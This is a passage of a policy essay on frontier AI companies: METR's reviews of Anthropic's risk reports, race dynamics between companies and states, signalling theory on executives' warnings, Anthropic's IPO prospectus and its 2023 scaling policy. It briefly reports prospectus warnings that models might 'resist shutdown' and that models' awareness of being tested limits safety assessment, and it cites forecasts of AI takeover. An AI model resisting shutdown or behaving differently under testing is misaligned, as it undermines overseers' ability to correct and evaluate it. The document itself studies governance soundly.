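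### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic publishes reports that rate the danger from its current models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In March, METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly. In May, METR was more critical of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating AI research, saying that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey was little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

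METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's August report. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report differed on this point. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the public version as saying that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public report would have thought the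 company was surer than it was, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial and Anthropic had some grounds for its wording. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

These ratings don't measure how hard it is to align superintelligence. Yudkowsky could accept that the July models were fairly safe, and Hubinger, who thinks Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, said much the same about present models. The ratings are more useful for checking Amodei's theory that careful companies can handle the danger as it grows, because the theory requires companies to notice when they are getting close to it. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It let outsiders check its reasoning and publish their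 disagreement, but it gave the public a more reassuring picture of its speed than the private evidence supported.

### Do rivals copy a careful company?

The best-known example of the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. The order fits Amodei's account, and Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit. But governments were also pressing the companies. Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, and at the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

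Rivals can also copy a company's safety framework but make it less strict. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if competitors are less careful. Counting the companies that have a framework therefore overstates how much safety has spread.

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators came much faster, on the same day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. The New Indian Express is unimpressed by the endorsements, which came within 48 hours, specified no rate of progress and required no sacrifice. It adds that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had phoned Trump to block a proposed self-regulator for the industry.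 A month later Musk posted "Dario is right". OpenAI's promise is more specific than Musk's praise, and outsiders can eventually check whether the evaluators have arrived and what they are allowed to see.

Anthropic's release of models with advanced hacking abilities is a more encouraging case. It had its Mythos models in February but offered them only to selected partners until June, so that those partners could repair their defences. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon also has advanced hacking abilities, and a manager there thanked people for their patience while the company made it safe to release. Anthropic may have shown its rivals that a company can delay a valuable model and survive. The rivals also had their own reasons to be careful, since a model that helps criminals break into banks could lead to lawsuits and anger governments.

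Biology has gone less well. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are strict enough to block a lot of legitimate research, that biologists joke about them, and that "competitors sometimes sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities". A strict filter inconveniences the company's customers, while everyone benefits from a prevented attack, so the market rewards the company with the looser filter. Recruits and journalists would have to put strong pressure on companies to be careful to offset this.

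OpenAI's own accident may also have influenced it more than Anthropic's example did. OpenAI says its safety work grew significantly faster after it responded to the Hugging Face incident. Companies can learn from a frightening failure without a careful competitor to copy, though access to such a competitor's methods may help them respond better.

It is also hard to tell from release dates whether Anthropic speeds its rivals up. In the same November week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers. Fable scored 65 on an index run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Carbon and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. But companies take months to train a model, so Google can't have built Carbon in response to Fable. At most, Google changed Carbon's release date. A longer-term effect is more plausible, because each leading model shows investors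 and rival engineers what is possible and gives customers a reason to expect more.

Anthropic's secrecy suggests it takes this effect seriously. When METR studied the company's research this autumn, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company can reduce the harm from leading by keeping its methods secret, but it can't hide the models it sells, and secrecy makes its safety claims harder to check.

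Rivals have readily copied Anthropic's documents and promises, and perhaps its staged releases, but some have exploited a safeguard that annoyed customers. This supports a weak version of the race to the top, in which rivals adopt a careful company's practices if they cost little or if the rivals have their own reasons to want them. There is much less evidence that rivals will follow its example when doing so means lasting commercial losses.

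### A model of the race

The argument about rivals also applies to countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather pause if the other pauses, and race only if the other races. Many people assume instead that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off racing whatever the other did, even if both feared disaster. If the paper is right, a binding promise to pause if the other side does too could be enough to stop the race. The pledge that protesters asked AI companies to make in March follows the same logic.

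Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out when each description is right. Most of the team is at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two members belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, describes two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine what they should do:

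- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, if the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. At C = 2, it is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Greater uncertainty makes a lead less decisive.

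Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone, and that a pausing state that wins has no chance of causing one. They take the 15 percent from surveys of researchers. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

Each state has two thresholds. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

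If its rival races, it should pause anyway when

C ≥ sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85. P is the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ measures how much a racing state gains on a pausing one. Both thresholds rise with the value of winning and fall as the state's own chance of winning rises. The formulas give these values of C.

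| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level race, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level race, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level race, smaller advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Always | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In the first row, if C is below 1.6, the states are in the world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, where both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each will pause if it believes the other will. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing any assurance. In the fourth world, Subversion, which appears when one state is well ahead, the leader pauses and its rival races to catch up. With the numbers in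 the last two rows, this happens if C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

A unilateral pause is therefore rational for a state above its second threshold. In Subversion the leader alone bears the disadvantage of pausing, whereas in Safe Harmony neither state has to bear it alone. If C is 2, pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 percent to 62 percent, but it is worthwhile because it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent.

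But a state that "pauses" in this model still has a 62 percent chance of winning, so it has slowed down for safety without leaving the race. If stopping meant giving up all chance of winning, and the rival carried on with the same 15 percent risk, the formulas would never favour stopping alone, however bad a catastrophe would be, because the state would lose the prize and face the same danger. The model therefore supports a careful slowdown by a leader much better than it supports the full unilateral stop that Alexander attacks. A full stop might still make sense if it slowed the rival or persuaded it to join, but the model leaves out both effects.

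It also leaves out much of Amodei's case. Every racing state runs the same risk, so a careful racer has no advantage over a reckless one. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, to keep building with more attention to safety, but guess that it would be rational only in very specific circumstances. Their players are states, whereas Anthropic competes with several companies. Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would be rational less often with more players.

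The New Indian Express calls Amodei's September essay a "Subversion document" because it assumes that China will keep racing and proposes chip controls to hold China back. But the table shows that as a leader gets further ahead, it can pause more easily, while its rival must fear catastrophe more before it will pause too. Chip controls might therefore help the United States slow down while making an agreement harder to reach. The newspaper also points out that when Trump says "Whoever wins AI, wins", he assumes the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for any agreement.

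Roussel and colleagues think this room may be growing because people are becoming more afraid of losing control. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the safety summits and institutes that followed. But in the model, governments' view of the danger is what counts, and the American president called fear of AI a "hoax" in September.

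### How much time is left

In July two METR researchers, writing with seven other economists, used simple models to explore how AI might accelerate AI research. METR wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration, and by November it had evidence of one. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff at Anthropic studied internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

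The main public evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If AI provides 80 percent of the extra speed, then without its help Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

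According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Programmers who write code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

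METR is reasonably independent. It takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models, and the investor David Sacks has complained that it shares investors and staff with Anthropic. The redactions are a bigger problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress could have pleased investors. That is a reason to want the evidence, though there is no sign that METR shaped its conclusion to help the sale.

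METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the study. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Full recursive self-improvement would require AI to do the most important work alone, and METR saw only some signs of AI moving in that direction.

Many people moved their forecasts earlier after reading the report. Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold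 in its safety framework. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly and thinks others have changed theirs too much. He tells readers to prepare for a very strange 2027, but also for the possibility that life still looks mostly normal in 2029.

These people changed their timelines more than their positions. Mowshowitz already wanted the companies to stop, and now he also wants Congress to demand the unredacted report. McCandlish took the findings as support for embedded evaluators, and promised new safety measures and a report from Anthropic. Both could fit the news into what they already believed. Faster progress makes a pause seem more urgent to someone who wants one, and a careful leader seem more valuable to someone who trusts Anthropic.

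A shorter timeline is nonetheless bad for any plan that works slowly. Recruits have less time to spread good practices between companies, and governments have less time to build the inspection systems that a worldwide pause would need. The shorter timeline also weakens Alexander's fallback, which is to race and then use the lead to work on alignment. If the whole industry moves twice as fast, a six-month lead shrinks to three. The careful companies could do as much alignment research in three months as they would have done in six only if AI had also doubled the speed of that research, and METR's index doesn't measure that.

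## What a company's statement can show about its intentions

Alexander's fallback depends on the careful companies giving up their lead when the time comes. Outsiders cannot check beforehand that they will, so they have to judge from what the companies say and do now. Most ask whether people like Amodei and Altman mean their warnings, which combines three separate questions.

A company's statement that it fears an AI catastrophe raises three separate questions. The first is whether the speaker believes the danger is real (sincerity), the second is whether the company will make sacrifices because of it (willingness), and the third is whether those sacrifices are enough (adequacy). A sincere company may make no sacrifices, just as a smoker may honestly fear lung cancer and not cut down at all. A willing company may still do too little, like a smoker who cuts down from forty cigarettes a day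 to thirty, finds it miserable, and dies of the disease anyway. Willingness doesn't prove sincerity either, since a company might hold back a model that is good at hacking only because its lawyers are worried about lawsuits.

Critics and defenders of the companies often answer different questions. In the testimony published by openparliament.ca, Krueger was addressing whether the companies are sincere when he called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false". David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, was addressing whether they are willing to act. Asianet Newsable reported that in September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree between themselves not to create it. Both men could be right, because a company can believe its own warnings and still be unwilling to stop.

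The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* treats the inadequacy of Amodei's proposed remedies as a sign that his fear is insincere. It calls the remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, reasonable but "not the response of someone who genuinely believes" that AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two. The inference has some force, because frightened people usually do more. But a frightened person may also propose modest remedies because he expects governments to reject anything stronger, or because he wants to keep his company.

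### When cheap talk is worth something

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines the term as plain conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". An executive's essay about extinction comes close to cheap talk.

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker whose interests are identical to the listener's can reveal everything and be believed. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener does no better than if the speaker had said nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly report only the rough range in which the truth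 lies.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that frontier AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders can't observe.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator thinks every score is equally likely and will set restrictions to match its best guess, but the company wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed exact scores, the company would understate the danger, so the regulator can trust only a report of "high" or "low", with the dividing line at 70. It sets restrictions at 35, the middle of the lower range, if the company says "low", and at 85 if the company says "high". When the true score is 70, the company wants restrictions at 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it gains nothing by misreporting which side of the line the score is on. If the company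 wanted restrictions 25 or more points looser, its statements would give the regulator no information about the danger.

Now suppose that alarm helps the company's business, so it wants the regulator to overreact by 10 points. The dividing line moves down to 30, and "high" means an average score of 65 instead of 85. A warning is therefore stronger evidence of danger when alarm would hurt the company that gives it. Much of the argument about whether the warnings are marketing is a disagreement about whether alarm hurts or helps the frontier companies.

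### Paying to be believed

A speaker can also gain credibility by accepting a loss that someone who didn't mean it would refuse. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a government to do this. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning, or it can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in when the government takes the loss and in whether the loss depends on what it does later, and that two other combinations are possible.

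Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The examples in the table come from the brief.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
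| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building large facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, often for years | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover some by following through | Investing in models that people can interpret |

One act can combine several kinds of costly signal. Anthropic and OpenAI tied their hands when they promised to admit embedded evaluators, and giving those evaluators access will be an instalment cost for as long as they stay.

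Quek defines a reducible cost as one that the signaller recovers only by doing what it said it would. Interpretable models don't fit this definition very well, because a company that makes its models easier to interpret may earn the money back through better products even if it never withholds a model for safety. Equipment for verifying a pause would be a better example, because the company gets little value from it unless there is a pause.

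Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over disputed territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. High costs of every kind made the threat more believable. Low costs helped only if the country could recover them by carrying out the threat. This suggests that people tend to discount small gestures, although the experiment tested a threat of war rather than a promise of restraint, and what people find convincing may differ from what is true.

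Even heavy spending on safety is poor evidence that a company cares about it if a company that didn't care would spend as much. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, says that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its safety-mindedness. Some of its safety spending would therefore make sense for a company that cared only about sales.

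Tying hands has a different weakness, since it works only if someone punishes a broken promise. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, though he noted that the reasoning behind this doesn't seem to hold in every real case. A government that abandons a public threat may have to answer to voters. A company that abandons a voluntary safety pledge mostly has to answer to its staff, customers and journalists, and if they don't punish it, the pledge committed the company to nothing.

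### Adding up the evidence

An outsider might combine a company's words and actions as in this example, which uses invented figures. Suppose she starts with even odds that the company is willing to bear real costs for safety. The company publishes a warning, which she thinks is twice as likely from a willing company as from an unwilling one, so her odds rise to 2:1, or 67 percent. It then delays a valuable model at real expense, which she thinks is five times as likely from a willing company, so the odds rise to 10:1, or 91 percent. Later it drops a safety pledge, which she thinks is half as likely from a willing company, so the odds fall to 5:1, or 83 percent.

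The table compares her with two other people who see the same events. One thinks the warning is marketing and ignores it, and the other starts out much more suspicious.

| | Starts at even odds | Starts at even odds, ignores the warning | Starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the warning | 67% | 50% | 18% |
| After the delay | 91% | 83% | 53% |
| After the dropped pledge | 83% | 71% | 36% |

Ignoring the warning changes the final estimate by only 12 points, because the delay counts for much more. How much someone trusted the company to begin with matters more than either. Someone who distrusted it can take full account of a costly delay and still think the company will probably put its own interests first.

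Warnings from one company are not independent evidence, because they share a cause. Whatever led the company to publish the first, whether fear or a marketing plan, will probably lead it to publish the second. Once the outsider has heard the first warning, she should expect another from either sort of company, so she should not double the odds again each time. If she did, ten warnings would take the odds from 1:1 to 1,024:1, and a company could prove its good character just by repeating itself.

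A company's later warning is better evidence of its intentions if circumstances have changed so much that a company warning for profit would have stopped. Actions can share a cause too. If a company delays two models because it is short of chips, neither delay is much evidence of concern for safety.

### The case that the fear is marketing

In June 2026 news outlets ran headlines saying that Anthropic had called for a pause on AI development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, disagreed in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. He argued that the company wanted people to talk about an "option" it didn't plan to take, and would point to less cautious rivals to justify rushing ahead. He called this a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and said it was perfectly timed for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic had filed confidentially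 for the listing that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

The New Republic argues that the warnings are also sales claims. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, that is a reason to invest as well as to be careful. If Anthropic is the responsible company, customers should prefer it to its rivals. The threat from China makes "the next funding round feel patriotic". The magazine points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published his January essay on the dangers of AI. Deals of this size usually take longer than that to agree, so the essay probably didn't cause the investment. But the timing shows that Anthropic could warn of catastrophe without scaring investors away.

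Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, suspects a competitive motive as well. Asianet Newsable quotes him calling the September appeals for slower progress "self-serving", because "competition is coming up fast" and a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. He also thought claims of danger could provide "hype & puffery" before a stock market listing. Whether he is right about competition depends partly on which rules the companies have asked lawmakers for.

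The strongest version of the marketing thesis can be true even if no one is lying. Amodei could believe everything he has written, and his essays would still be weak evidence of future restraint if a company with no plans for restraint would have published much the same thing.

### Fears older than the companies

A cruder version of the thesis, that the companies invented the fear to sell AI, is false. Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, from December 2024, quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote it nearly a year before he and others formally founded OpenAI. That June he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He had no AI product to sell then, though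 he was plainly interested in the companies as well as the danger. Krueger accepts that executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote their products.

Lovely also asks why the largest technology companies don't spread the fear if it is so good for business. When he went through their leaders' public statements, he found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg, at least, expected warnings like Musk's to be bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, he met Musk in 2014 hoping to make him tone them down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

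This is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it is weaker against the claim that fear of AI benefits a few companies. Nvidia sells chips to all of them and gains little by seeming more careful than a rival, whereas Anthropic competes partly on trust. Lovely's survey is also out of date. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, called for "deliberate pacing" in September 2026.

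Lovely noticed that Altman and Amodei both became more cheerful in public as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". If warnings were mainly a way to raise money, they should have grown louder as the companies needed more money. The warnings did grow louder again by 2026, but AI agents were then attacking real companies and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the timing fits either sincere fear or a wish to raise money.

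Axios' account of September 2026 is harder to reconcile with the view that the warnings are marketing. It describes the companies as "in full panic" about public hostility to AI, and most afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop it. Warning of catastrophe may therefore help a company with investors but hurt it with voters and politicians.

### Honest fear and convenient conclusions

People can also be honestly afraid and still reason their way to whatever suits their company. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That could affect which arguments they find convincing even if none of them is lying. The New Republic, despite its talk of sales pitches, argues that hypocrisy is too simple an explanation. The magazine says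 that if a company tried to stop, its employees would leave for competitors, its value would collapse and its investors would sue.

Coxon said that many executives sound more worried in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if their fear were a sales technique. An employee of one leading company, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant," told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine. Lovely doesn't name the employee, and Coxon's account is only his impression, but Coxon had just resigned in protest and had little reason to flatter his former colleagues. Pure marketing therefore looks like the least likely explanation, at least for Anthropic, where Hubinger and others confirmed much of what Coxon said.

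Private conversations can't separate sincere fear from self-deception, because people who deceive themselves believe what they are saying. What the company decides in hard cases is more useful evidence. Someone who reasons honestly about uncertain evidence should sometimes reach conclusions that go strongly against the company's interests. If every close decision favours carrying on, each time for a new and plausible reason, self-deception becomes more likely. This pattern is easier to spot if the company wrote down a rule before it knew what it would lose by following it.

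### Private messages and sworn testimony

A lawsuit made public some private writings by OpenAI founders. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk invested $38 million in OpenAI in its first years and later accused Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, of betraying its original purpose for money. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. ABC News reported that Musk and Altman both said they had wanted OpenAI to develop AGI safely for the benefit of humanity, and that each side accused the other of trying to control it.

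In Musk v. Altman, OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's old texts and emails to portray him as power-hungry and initially happy with a for-profit company (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman sought personal profit. The trial's second week began with Brockman's personal journal (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

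Private messages and journals are less likely than essays to be public relations, because people seldom expect a jury to read them. But the founders wanted things from one another when they wrote, and each side's lawyers looked for passages that would embarrass the other, so this evidence isn't neutral. In this case the lawyers used it mostly to argue about money and control, which has more to do with willingness than with sincerity, since a person who fears AI may also want to own it, perhaps because of that fear.

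Musk, for example, said under oath that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk was running an AI company himself. The judge had called this "ironic" when Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert about extinction, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. She wouldn't let that expert, Stuart Russell, discuss a catastrophic or extinction event, The Mendocino Voice reports. The jury found for OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the trial did little to test whether anyone's fear of extinction was reasonable or real.

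Altman testified too, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The lawyers cited testimony from former OpenAI figures, including Toner, to attack his credibility (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

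An oath makes lying riskier, but mainly when someone can expose the lie. The economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a range. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Where sworn testimony falls on that range depends on the claim. Old emails could confirm or refute Altman's testimony that Musk had once pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI. The oath adds little to Altman's statement that he believes he is honest, or to anyone's professed fear of extinction, because emails can't refute those claims.

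### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe its dangers again when it went public. It filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and American regulators declared the registration effective on 18 November, the day the company priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). A company that sells shares this way is liable to investors for important falsehoods and omissions in its prospectus.

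Anthropic's IPO filing lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX. The filing includes a warning that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes warnings that models might "resist shutdown" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

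These passages are weaker evidence of fear than they look. Lawyers tend to list every danger, because leaving one out exposes a company to lawsuits much more than listing one too many. The warning suggests that Anthropic and its lawyers thought the danger too serious to omit, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is.

The warning probably cost Anthropic little with investors, either. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, remarks that if the company kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor can't protect himself from extinction by buying something else, so he has little financial reason to pay less for the shares because of it. Anthropic sold them above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, and they closed 17 percent higher on the first day. (The closing value of $1.3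 trillion looks like a fall from $1.5 trillion only because it leaves out shares not yet issued.)

Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The founders' letter does say they started Anthropic partly to help the world avoid AI's dangers, but it mentions the benefits first. Mowshowitz's finding counts against the theory that AI companies voice fear as marketing, since a document written for investors should have made more of the danger if fear attracted them. It also gives reason to doubt that Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, unless the company was only avoiding promises that might worry shareholders.

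The filing's more specific admissions are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the sentence about humanity. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic conceded in a draft that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission is unflattering, and outside evaluators can check it. Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" in the draft, but didn't say how much it spends on it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. That warning is more sober about the race to the top than Amodei's essays are, though careful lawyers would have included it whatever he believed.

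As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. If people stay in charge of that process, this is consistent with Amodei's November essay, which warned about AI that builds its successors unaided. But the essay emphasizes the danger, while the prospectus emphasizes the commercial need. The prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic plans to do, because investors can sue over it much more easily than over an essay.

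## Which safety promises the companies have kept, weakened or dropped

Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic will do what its prospectus describes, but they can check what happened to its earlier promises. The most important is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company published in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. For more than two years, the policy included a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company's safety measures couldn't keep up.

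### What Anthropic promised in 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state which AI capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. METR expected voluntary commitments to be too weak to contain the risk, and saw them as a first step.

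The policy Anthropic (2023) adopted sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

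Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a model's level. It would test for the next level every three months, and each time a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. Anthropic meant the tests to give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give warning at 100. If a test just short of 100 finds nothing, the next one comes just short of 400, which still leaves time to stop.

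Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test raised the alarm and the safeguards weren't ready. Unless the alarm was false, training would resume only after the company had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the model and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

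Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

### What it kept

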